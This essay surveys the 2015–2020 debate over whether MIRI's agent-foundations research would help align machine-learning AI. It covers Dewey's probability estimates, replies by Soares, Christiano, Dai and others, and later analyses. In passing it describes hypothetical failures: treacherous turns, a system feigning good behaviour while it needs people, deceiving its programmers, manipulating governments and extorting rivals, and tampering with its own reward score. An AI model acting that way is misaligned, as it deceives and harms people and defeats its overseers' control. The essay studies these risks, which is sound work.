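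## Daniel Dewey's 2017 estimate of a one-in-ten chance of usefulness

Open Philanthropy had promised in 2016 to say more about its doubts. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, did so in mid-2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dewey (2017) put the chance that highly reliable agent design (HRAD) would be very helpful at about 10%. The essay is the fullest public critique of the programme from those years.

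Dewey gave his own opinion, not an official one. Colleagues, technical advisors and MIRI's staff had disagreed with parts of a first draft, and sometimes with one another. He thought some of what he had written was very likely mistaken, but he preferred to publish a clear statement that others could answer rather than revise it indefinitely.

### MIRI's case in four steps

Dewey understood HRAD as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". The pieces should eventually combine into a description of a whole AI system pursuing a goal, perhaps an improved version of AIXI, ignoring efficiency. Ideally, the research would also explain why no other description was satisfactory.

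He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why this was so important. Open Philanthropy's staff had tried to write down detailed arguments, but these did not persuade them or seem to capture MIRI's views. Dewey fell back on a simpler argument, which he and Holden Karnofsky had put into words:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene once some plausible kinds of system become capable enough.
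2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, and should start by working one out.

On this reading, MIRI wanted the kind of understanding that protects against problems nobody has thought of, and was not trying to prevent any particular failure. Dewey compared this to basic science, in which people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing sensed that something lacked an explanation and went on to find truths that would have been hard to predict. Basic science can also help engineers state what they are guaranteeing and design better tests.

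Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, for most, and perhaps all, of MIRI's reasons. He also agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of how it worked that made them confident it was aligned. He doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

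### What the percentages measure

Dewey attached a credence, or degree of belief, to each stage of his argument.

| Credence | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|
| 25% | People will be able to apply HRAD's descriptions productively to early advanced AI systems |
| 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time advanced AI becomes possible, if they did little other alignment research |
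| 75% | Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD |
| 10% | Mature HRAD would be very helpful, allowing for a reasonable amount of other alignment research |

Dewey put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and called the 20% and the 10% approximate. The last two apply only if HRAD has reached "a high level of maturity", so a donor who doubted that MIRI would get that far would have to lower them.

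The small drop from 25% to 20% shows that Dewey mainly doubted whether HRAD would apply, rather than whether it would help if it did. If HRAD can help only where it applies, these figures imply a four-in-five chance that an applicable theory would help.

### Applying the theory to real systems

Dewey called HRAD a "complete axiomatic approach", meaning that its researchers look for axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and are desirable in themselves or for their consequences. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to HRAD, and he knew of nobody who had applied them to a real system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. Dewey thought work on logical uncertainty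 might inspire people too, but he considered this a much weaker case than MIRI's.

Perhaps too few people had tried, but Dewey thought it more likely that the approach was unpromising. Still, he said that attempts to apply HRAD to current systems were the most likely way for his estimate to rise. When a commenter complained that HRAD got no feedback from experiments, Dewey suggested looking at the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It has to estimate the result of a search through possible moves that would take too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. HRAD might help people understand how such a program could fail. MIRI's supporters could have attempted this test in 2017, without waiting for advanced AI.

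Dewey also worried about how much computation HRAD's descriptions would require. Engineers might have to approximate them, and the approximations might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He had not gathered evidence on this point.

Even a correct description might use unhelpful concepts. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can learn to predict the next one. In theory, someone might describe the network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how it works or might fail.

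A large part of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case.

### The lack of advocates, and the exception for decision theory

HRAD had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. He thought a reasonable number of outsiders would recognise good basic science of AI, even in an unfamiliar style, and that many more would be interested if it applied to systems like their own. He relied partly on the 2016 reviews, and most on the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

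MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual way of writing could explain some of the indifference. Dewey doubted they explained most of it, because the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately and some had admired the HOL paper. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed. Stuart Russell's group, CHAI, was publishing on value specification and on systems that accept correction. If dislike of MIRI were the main obstacle, it should have kept researchers away from these topics too.

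One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, replied that the field's reaction meant little because most researchers had never come across the problems MIRI studied. This is a fair objection to treating the whole field's silence as evidence, but it does not apply to the technical advisors, who had studied the work and took alignment seriously. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had found one advocate of the kind Dewey thought was missing, the unnamed machine-learning researcher who praised logical induction.

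Dewey described a case in which he thought experts' indifference was misleading. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, though far fewer professional philosophers supported it than he would have expected. He based this view mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and partly on the absence of good objections. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for other philosophers' lack of interest.

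Dewey did not excuse the AI researchers in the same way, because he knew of no similar group who had studied HRAD and come away convinced. He trusted people who had looked closely over those who had not, which is sensible but left him relying on a handful of people in each case. Because decision theory is part of HRAD, he was already confident that one part of the programme was good work that its natural audience had overlooked. This did not raise his estimate much, since a result can advance philosophy without helping anyone build a safe machine.

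### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey based his preferred alternative on Paul Christiano's writing, but he meant a broader family of methods. In most machine learning, a system learns how to make decisions as a by-product of training for something else, such as earning a high reward. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning directly. People would demonstrate how to think through a decision, or give feedback on the system's reasoning, until it reasoned in ways they approved of.

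If this worked, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could learn rules of thumb and sanity checks along with formal principles, so its designers would not have to settle which decision theory was correct. Dewey also wanted it to recognise unfamiliar situations and doubtful predictions, and to respond by consulting people more and acting more cautiously.

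Dewey did not think the system would need to imitate human judgement perfectly. He quoted Christiano's argument that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system that started out roughly right would also ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and over time this would correct its remaining errors.

One commenter objected that such a system could never surpass human judgement. Christiano answered that a person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on a task and train a successor to do it in milliseconds, so a series of systems could become far more capable while still reasoning in ways people would endorse.

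Dewey expected this approach to cope better with unforeseen problems than a formal theory, which requires researchers to notice and solve every critical problem before anyone builds the system. If a lack of HRAD-style understanding created hidden dangers, he thought some would probably appear first in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He accepted that this would not reveal every danger. Nick Bostrom, for example, had described "treacherous turns", failures that appear only in very capable systems. Another commenter explained that a misaligned system might behave well for as long as it needed people's cooperation.

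He gave three reasons for not going above 75%. Learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a person. Some part of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary for reliability. He also said his arguments were loose, with little research behind them.

### Getting from 20% to 10%

Dewey did not show how the 75% reduced his estimate from 20% to 10%. The simplest calculation treats the 75% as the chance that other research succeeds and makes HRAD unnecessary. HRAD would then matter only in the remaining 25% of cases, which gives

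20% × 25% = 5%,

or half of his figure.

The numbers agree if HRAD could still help in some cases where the other research succeeds. If the chance of this is x, then

10% = (25% × 20%) + (75% × x),

and x is about 7%. Dewey wrote that success would not leave "much room" for HRAD, which is not the same as none. His remark that logical uncertainty might be necessary for reliability describes one way in which both could matter.

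The 5% figure also assumes that HRAD is no more likely to help when the alternative fails. Dewey had reason to think it was, because learning from humans suited the AI methods of 2017, while much of his hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would be different. Suppose HRAD had a 40% chance of helping whenever the alternative failed. Its overall chance of helping would then be 25% × 40%, or 10%, even if it were no use when the alternative succeeded.

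The 75% could also be read as a comparison of two research programmes rather than a chance of success, since the better one can still fail. If the alternative had an even chance of working, HRAD's share would be 20% × 50%, or 10%. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted Christiano in the thread as putting his own approach at "something like 50-50". However, Dewey wrote of "high credence" that something in this general area would work, which suggests a figure well above 50%.

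Dewey's respect for MIRI's staff probably also kept his final estimate from being lower. He thought it would be wrong to assign a probability as low as 1% to their views being closer to the truth than his. Any of these explanations could be right, and his figures were too rough for the difference between 5% and 10% to mean much.

### Soares's reply

In a comment on Dewey's essay, Nate Soares accepted the argument about design mistakes as a decent summary but reworded the third step to say that mistakes that look small early in the design can make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length at the start. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws.

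Soares did not expect advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. Otherwise, the flaw might leave the system misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. A careful team would then be stuck, unable to work out how to align the system in a reasonable time.

Dewey found this particularly helpful because it removed the least plausible part of the case he had reconstructed, the claim that a minor slip leads directly to disaster. But it also meant that HRAD's value depended on whether a team that could see a problem could fix it by trial and error, and Dewey was more hopeful about that than MIRI was.

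They had more trouble over which failures HRAD was supposed to prevent. Soares said MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee, and chose basic problems whose solutions would help with many of them. His example was logical uncertainty, which any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face. Dewey replied that this looked like choosing research without any concrete failure in mind.

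Soares then named some dangers. A system might mislead its programmers because their false beliefs helped it achieve its goal, or it might pursue something that matched the intended goal only while it was weak. He expected HRAD to help with such failures "in a gestalt way", by improving people's general understanding of advanced AI. His examples answered Dewey's doubt about whether MIRI had particular dangers in mind, but he did not explain how a theory of logical uncertainty would help anyone stop a system from deceiving its programmers. He said there was usually no simple relationship between a research problem and a failure. That made it hard for an outsider to tell whether solving one of the problems had reduced any of the dangers.

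On the lack of precedents, Soares thought AIXI's influence had been limited partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful basic theory, and pointed out that Bayesian justifications were still useful in machine learning. Dewey said he was thinking about this so he could respond well, and the exchange ended there.

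Soares's examples show that basic theory can help engineers, but they are weaker precedents for the complete description of an agent that Dewey had looked for. Bayes' theorem, for instance, covers only how to revise a belief in light of evidence. Another commenter, Kaj, suggested that HRAD might not need to be complete. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". Temporal logic covers only part of a program's design but makes some common errors easier to avoid. Dewey called the comparison interesting.

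Dewey and Soares may have been arguing about different aims. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Rice (2020) distinguished the hope of becoming less confused about reasoning from the hope of a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Rice listed Soares's "gestalt" reply under the first and Dewey's objections under the second. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) added that Dewey seemed to attribute an even more ambitious aim to MIRI, a theory that could predict how any AI system would behave. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for HRAD on that basis.

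If they were right, Dewey's 25% was partly an estimate for a harder task than the one MIRI had set itself. Some of his doubts would remain under the more modest aim, because researchers would still have to apply a better general understanding of reasoning to a particular system, and his point about unhelpful concepts applies there too.

### Wei Dai, Steinhardt and Christiano on the alternative

Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, challenged the 75%. He worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much discussion online. People at MIRI had looked into it but had not written down their criticisms, so each reader might find one or two objections, decide they were tolerable, and never learn of the others. Dai thought the approach was among the most promising available,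 but that it was much too early to treat it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisors, asked whether this also applied in the other direction, since Christiano had spent far fewer words explaining himself. Steinhardt had spent more time on MIRI's approach but felt he understood Christiano's better. He had objections to Christiano's approach but expected it to be significantly useful even if they were sound. Dewey conceded that Dai's worry had some merit but still found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid than those for HRAD.

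Dai suspected that Christiano's case was easier to follow because nobody had yet forced him to deal with the hard parts. For example, an AI forbidden to use a potentially dangerous technique has to compete with systems that use it freely, and explaining how the restricted AI could keep up would complicate Christiano's case. Steinhardt said this did not match his experience. He had followed MIRI since 2011 and thought he had found, or would have found, nearly all his objections to its work on his own. He was more sympathetic to the idea that machine-learning researchers might share a blind spot about methods like their own, which led Dai to question the advisors' backgrounds.

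Christiano himself replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, to the point that he was writing code. He also thought that many of their problems would sooner or later come up for MIRI:

- Logical inductors and Solomonoff induction have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.
- Both programmes have to break difficult thinking into small steps, which people carry out in Christiano's version and computer circuits in MIRI's.
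- Both need to define what people would want if they could reflect for longer. Christiano thought MIRI had escaped criticism on this point by staying vague.

Christiano concluded that there was good reason to work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or logical uncertainty. Dai said this made sense, but he doubted Christiano's further claim that solving agent foundations would also solve the problem of breaking thinking into steps. Dai also thought HRAD might have the advantage of drawing mainstream AI research away from systems that nobody understands, which Christiano's method would always have to compete with. Another commenter thought both programmes were very unlikely to achieve this.

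Nobody fully answered Dai's point about scrutiny. Steinhardt and Christiano gave reasons for preferring the newer approach, but it still lacked the years of criticism that MIRI's had received, and Dewey had listed the shortage of research on it among his doubts. A reader convinced by Dai should lower the 75%, which would raise the final estimate, though not far. Dewey's 20% already assumed little other alignment research, so he thought HRAD would probably not help much even without a promising rival.

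### How much HRAD work to fund

In considering the size of a grant, Dewey weighed more than the 10% chance that HRAD would be very helpful. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. HRAD was less useful for this because few AI researchers supported it. On the other hand, as Open Philanthropy had noted in 2016, other funders were less likely to support it. MIRI could also expand with more money, whereas other safety projects had often needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well.

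Dewey therefore treated the shortage of advocates both as evidence that HRAD would not work and as a reason to expect few recruits. If he had misjudged why researchers were uninterested, both conclusions would be weaker.

One reader, Eli, suspected that Dewey would have approved of MIRI's current size whatever it was, and suggested imagining the institute at half or double that size. Even at Dewey's 10%, Eli would have wanted everyone available to work on the problem. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, Good Ventures, had plenty of money and few good opportunities in AI safety. Dewey's essay does not directly answer either commenter, because he had not estimated what an additional researcher would contribute.

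Dewey wanted HRAD work to continue at a scale that would keep producing evidence about whether it could apply to advanced AI, and would give other researchers a chance to come across it and become advocates. That way, if the work was more important than it looked, people would be reasonably likely to find out. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right to him for this purpose, and he was "ambivalent" about recommending that Good Ventures fund more.

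## The dispute over whether a theory of ideal agents helps align machine-learning systems

Dewey's main doubt, that nobody would be able to apply MIRI's theory to real AI systems, was part of a longer debate over whether a theory of ideal agents could help align machine-learning systems. In such systems a training process shapes most of the reasoning, and no programmer writes it down. MIRI's researchers and their critics carried on the debate from 2015 to 2020, mostly on LessWrong and related forums. The main critics were alignment researchers who shared MIRI's worry about advanced AI but disagreed about which research would reduce the danger.

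### Solving the problem on an unlimited computer

In *MIRI's Approach*, an essay for MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser, Nate Soares explained how MIRI chose its problems. MIRI asked what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Soares imagined a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Even with that much computing power, nobody would know what program to write.

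For some tasks, the programmer would know. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict the box's past behaviour, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. This is roughly a limited version of AIXI. It is far too slow to use, but it solves computer vision in principle.

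The box has to be indestructible because the program, like AIXI, would otherwise tamper with its own score. A diamond-making program has no score, so it has to find the diamond in its own model of the world. Nobody knew how to write a model that allowed this, even with unlimited computing power.

Soares thought this meant that important concepts were missing. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas chess moves do not. Someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program. Shannon's ideal program of 1950 supplied the basic ideas, and 46 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion without searching the whole tree of moves.

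Probability theory was Soares's other main example. He thought researchers could have got quite far with neural networks without it, but would have lacked a way to check, for instance, which possibilities a system had ruled out in advance and so could never learn. He expected the missing theory to be useful whatever design advanced AI had.

Soares also had a precedent from modern AI. The founders of Google DeepMind had named Shane Legg's thesis, which builds on AIXI, as one of four signs that the time was right to start working on general AI. But the thesis encouraged people to build a system, whereas Soares needed examples of theory helping people make one safe.

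One reader suggested that if a problem looks impossible even with unlimited computing power, the assumptions behind it may be wrong, and that the extra power might make the problem harder. Jessica Taylor of MIRI soon gave an example in which extra power does cause trouble.

### Reasoning that the designers do not understand

In 2017 Taylor distinguished between a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, and its subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers do not understand. AlphaGo's top level includes a search through possible moves, games against itself and a standard method for adjusting its neural networks. Its subsystem reasoning is whatever happens inside the network that suggests moves. That network may in some sense predict what each move will lead to, but nobody designed how it does so.

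Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that MIRI's agenda discusses, has the same division. Its top level keeps the programs that best predict the data. Taylor expected that, with enough computing power, programs containing agents with their own goals would come to dominate. Users would then rely on reasoners they had not designed and could not inspect.

Taylor used this distinction to reconstruct MIRI's main argument for highly reliable agent design (HRAD). According to this argument, the first AI systems powerful enough to determine how the arrival of advanced AI turns out will be good enough at planning to predict complicated situations and carry out plans that take months or years. Ordinary AI development will not produce this ability at the top level, so it will appear in subsystems with more or less random goals, leading to catastrophe. HRAD was an attempt to find a simple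 core of good planning that designers could put at the top level. They would still have to give the system the right goal, so HRAD could solve only part of the alignment problem.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the essay, was most sceptical of the first step. AlphaGo plans its moves without a concept of the physical world, and he thought the first decisive systems might also plan only within certain domains. He was inclined to think training would push a subsystem's goal towards something reasonable, though the example of Solomonoff induction made him less sure.

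Taylor described other ways to avoid the danger. People could do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, or find a way to align a system whose planning stays in a subsystem. The top level might also stay in control without any new theory. AlphaGo's search already handled a small part of the problem of logical uncertainty, and the lack of a full theory had not caused trouble.

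She also conceded that nobody had clearly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to study good planning. The choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. This gap is significant because a reader could accept every step of her argument and still see no reason to fund MIRI's research.

In one correction, Soares said he did not think designers had to understand good planning to build a very capable system. He worried that they could build one without that understanding, and would have been less worried if they could not. He thought designers who did understand good planning would be better able to design systems whose planning happened in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

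### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky defended MIRI's indirect approach in a 2018 dialogue set in a world where people have learned to build rockets by trial and error but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. In the dialogue, Beth's group wants to reach the Moon and is studying how to fire a cannonball into orbit around the Earth, but Alfonso cannot see why. The cannonball stands for MIRI's simplified models of agents. In Rice and Manheim's summary, trying to align advanced AI without understanding agents would be like trying to reach the Moon without calculus.

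The 2015 essay *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory* uses an earlier version of the analogy to respond to people who asked which disaster a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent. It compares them to someone who asks what would go wrong on a rocket without calculus, and who imagines a pilot failing to add up tiny vectors fast enough to correct the course. Soares made the same point in his reply to Dewey, saying that HRAD would help with many failures in a general way.

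The analogy explains why a useful theory might look irrelevant to an outsider, but a useless theory would look irrelevant too. Practice has also sometimes preceded theory. Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016, pointed out in another discussion that people made cannons before Newtonian mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. Kosoy was defending theory, arguing that success by trial and error does not rule out a better way.

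Whether trial and error is good enough for AI depends on how bad a failure would be. Rocket engineers can learn from a crash, but MIRI feared that the first serious failure of a very capable AI system might leave no chance to try again. This was MIRI's main reason for wanting the theory early, and one reader complained that the dialogue left it out. The same reader noted that Beth knows where the Moon is, while people who want to align AI also have to work out what they want it to do.

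### Christiano on self-trust

Paul Christiano argued that at least one of MIRI's problems would largely be solved without dedicated work. His undated Arbital essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, discusses the difficulty behind the Löbian obstacle, which is how a system can trust its own reasoning well enough to approve a successor.

Suppose a system, A, shares its designers' values and can estimate any quantity as well as they can. To decide whether to build another system, B, A must estimate how much good B would do, and this estimate, like any other, will not be predictably too high or too low. A will therefore decide as well as its designers would. If so, researchers will solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to such an AI.

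Christiano also thought that an AI system's trust in itself should rest on a record of reliability instead of formal proof, and one advisor expressed the same view in a review of the HOL paper. On this view, a system should treat its own opinions much as it would treat those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that can still be outweighed by new considerations.

He applied this to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Someone who learns that they assigned it 49% can change their mind and believe it. But once they do, the sentence is false, unless it refers only to their earlier opinion.

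Christiano considered two objections. The first was that a long series of self-improvements would require extreme confidence in each one. He answered that the series need not be long. Ten changes that each make a system 30% more productive would multiply its productivity by

1.3^10 ≈ 13.8,

by which time the original designers' work would be obsolete. He also thought the most dangerous kind of error was unusual, because it would have to leave the system behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal. Older versions could watch newer ones for signs of this.

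The second objection was that designers might leave some valid pattern of reasoning out of a system. The system would then treat that pattern as a mistake and design successors that rejected it too. Christiano replied that any system that aims for accurate predictions will come to accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce them.

Christiano has a strong argument against the claim that proof-based self-trust is an urgent problem. The self-trust of logical inductors supports his argument, although MIRI had to develop a new theory to show that they have it. But Christiano assumes a system that already has the right values and good judgement. Taylor's argument is about how anyone would get the first such system, so Christiano's objection does not refute it.

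### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano described "prosaic AGI", the kind of AI he thought alignment researchers should concentrate on. It is artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers might build it from roughly the machine-learning methods they already have. Research on aligning such a system is called prosaic alignment. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, partly because learning from large amounts of data had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years compared with methods that required people to understand how to think.

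Christiano agreed with MIRI that the default outcome was dangerous. He imagined an AI system trained with rewards to run a company for profit. A very capable system might make cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort rivals. The company's shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the system's hardware and reward signal. Nobody knew how to train such a system to pursue what they really wanted instead of a number that was easy to calculate.

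He thought researchers could work on this problem almost as well in 2016 as when the system existed, because they could already write code that might become such a system with enough computing power. Waiting would have limited benefit even if the right solution depended entirely on some unknown detail of the design. For example, if the most likely design had a 25% chance of being right, knowing the design in advance would make research at most four times as fast. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, which was also when it was most likely to be prosaic.

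Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that proving a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible approach, and that the existing arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to do so. If the problem was impossible, it was important to find out, because people would then have to rely on agreements to hold back dangerous systems.

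This is a good argument for working on prosaic alignment even if MIRI's pessimism was justified. Christiano claimed only that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, and the argument does not show that agent foundations was useless.

Outsiders also had trouble finding out exactly why MIRI was so pessimistic. One participant in a discussion of *Thoughts on the feasibility of prosaic AGI alignment* admitted to responding to "a stereotyped caricature" of MIRI's view, because people at MIRI did not say much about what they thought.

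### Whether intelligence has an exact theory

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to name the assumption that made MIRI's approach seem natural to its supporters, and called it "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly and prove things about. Ngo thought it was more like fitness in evolutionary biology, a concept just as central to its field but with no simple equation, because an animal's fitness depends on almost everything about the animal and its environment. He thought so because the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks all looked messy. He has since moved close to the view he was criticising.

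Abram Demski of MIRI thought Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. Like Ngo, he considered rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, but he did not think this was a reason to give up on theory. Biologists, in his view, had good reason to want a theory of evolution even though fitness is hard to define precisely. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he said he did not believe in one true rationality or decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused" about what intelligence and agency are.

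Others did hold a view like the one Ngo described. Daniel Filan, a former MIRI intern who did not work there, expected a theory of reasoning with limited resources to be about as neat as electromagnetism. He said he would be less interested in AIXI if he did not believe this. Kosoy thought that at least some aspects of rationality resembled momentum, but argued that mathematics can be useful even when a concept is not exact. Economists, for instance, build successful models of demand.

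A reader offered matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, as some evidence for Ngo's side. The simple method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n^3 steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 and n^2.4 steps, but each is more complicated than the last. Better ways of reasoning might also be messier. Kosoy replied that a simple method is enough if the number of steps only has to grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition of an efficient trader in logical induction is similarly loose. Engineers usually need more speed than that, so the example is still a reason to expect practical systems to be messier than the theory.

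Ngo later restated his objection as a doubt that intelligence has a meaningful limit, a "perfect rationality" that researchers could study to understand real minds. He asked whether anyone would have discovered evolution by thinking about animals that live forever or have endless offspring. Demski partly agreed, but he thought Ngo had misread logical induction. Earlier theories described a reasoner that already knows every consequence of its beliefs, whereas logical induction describes how a limited reasoner improves. Demski saw agent foundations as an attempt to make an inherited ideal of rationality more realistic.

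Ngo was unconvinced that this would work if the ideal made no sense. Demski answered that ordinary decision theory was already useful despite being even more idealised than AIXI. People who calculate expected gains often make better choices, even though nobody calculates them perfectly.

### How far a loose theory can reach

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also doubted MIRI's approach, was less concerned with whether rationality was "real" than with how precise a theory had to be before anyone could build on it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python does not have to think about how the machine adds numbers. People can build something as complicated as a search engine because it rests on many layers, each of which hides such details and almost never fails.

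A loose theory can still support conclusions about things closely related to it. Doctors can use the theory of evolution, for example, to predict that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Filan's example was the political theory of liberalism, which was far from exact but helped people design governments that protected freedom. Shah accepted this as an impressive case of building one level above a loose theory, but he thought it was very hard to build two levels above one. MIRI's theory would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AGI, and that seemed to him like too many levels. He was more hopeful about loose theories of machine-learning safety because they were directly about the systems people were building.

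Issa Rice's working notes, *Something like realism about rationality*, divide Shah's argument into three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a loose theory to build something two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are at least two levels above theories of ideal reasoning.
3. Those theories will always be loose.

Rice guessed that Demski would reject the third premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would reject the first. If that is right, MIRI's researchers disagreed with Shah for different reasons. Rice also noticed that even a precise theory might not help with AI systems built without it. Shah's argument would then apply even if Demski was right that such a theory is possible.

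### Four cases for the research

Critics often attacked a claim that a particular supporter of MIRI had never made. Rice and Manheim tried to reduce this confusion by distinguishing four arguments for HRAD.

| Case for HRAD | What the research has to provide | Who argued for it | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about AI safety | Wei Dai | The research might speed up dangerous AI |
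| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents, whether or not they form an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Rob Bensinger | Loose ideas may not reach real systems (Shah), and other research also makes people less confused (Ngo) |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one well-understood agent | Demski, who thought such a theory possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory (Christiano and Shah), or the theory may not apply to practical systems (Dewey) |
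| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher | The same as for precise specification |

For precise specification, the theory has to cover only some advanced system that people can understand, whereas for prediction it would have to cover every advanced system, including those that developers had trained by methods nobody understood. Kosoy thought prediction too ambitious a goal, because no method can analyse every possible program.

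Wentworth had a less literal kind of prediction in mind, and wanted a theory of agents that would be useful in roughly the way statistical mechanics is. Quantum mechanics in principle determines how a gas behaves, but nobody could do the calculation particle by particle. Statistical mechanics adds no new laws, yet it lets physicists predict the gas's temperature and pressure.

Ngo's doubts about an exact theory therefore count against precise specification and prediction but not against deconfusion, which allows the final theory to be loose. Ngo was enthusiastic about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. Shah's argument about levels is the one that threatens deconfusion, though even he made an exception for some of it. He thought it was valuable to work out why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI, since that question is directly about safety.

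Christiano's programme threatened more of the cases for HRAD at once. All of them except incidental utility rest on the claims that HRAD is the most important research and that nobody can align very capable AI without it. If his approach, prosaic alignment, worked, those claims would be false however good the theory was. The incidental benefits would remain, since Dai thought decision theory could help people understand how AI systems might fail, whatever other research achieved.

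Dai worried that better theories of reasoning might help developers build more powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe, and gave this as a reason for having stopped work on decision theory. This objection applies to all four cases and is strongest if the theory succeeds, so a critic who thinks HRAD will never influence real systems has little reason to share it.

### How hard alignment would be without the theory

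When Shah and Demski compared their views, much of their apparent disagreement about rationality disappeared. Shah broke MIRI's hopes into three claims: people can learn more about ideal agents, this will help them build AI systems that they understand better, and it will happen in time to affect real systems. He accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but he was so much more pessimistic about making AI safe without the theory that he worked as though it would arrive in time.

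Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the alternative in much the same way. As Yudkowsky understood him, Christiano believed that a large project could take an AI system that mostly did what people wanted and make it do so very exactly, using more computing power and at most six months of repairs. Yudkowsky compared this with the history of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new data resembling their training examples. If Christiano were right, he thought, researchers would have had these networks working reliably within six months of inventing them. The comparison is a fair warning that machine-learning methods can take a long time to become reliable, but it is only one example, and it does not show that the remaining errors would be catastrophic.

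The disagreement over whether ordinary methods will work matters more to a donor than whether intelligence resembles momentum. A donor who expects those methods to fail can reasonably fund a theory with a small chance of success, while one who expects them to work with effort will see the same small chance as a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

### Whether research could change the kind of AI that people build

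Precise specification assumes that someone will build advanced AI from the new theory instead of using whatever methods are standard. Taylor's account of HRAD makes a similar assumption, that designers will choose systems whose planning they understand. Shah thought MIRI mainly hoped to influence how researchers did machine learning. If it hoped to replace machine learning, he wanted to know when the theory would start to account for how much computation a system needs.

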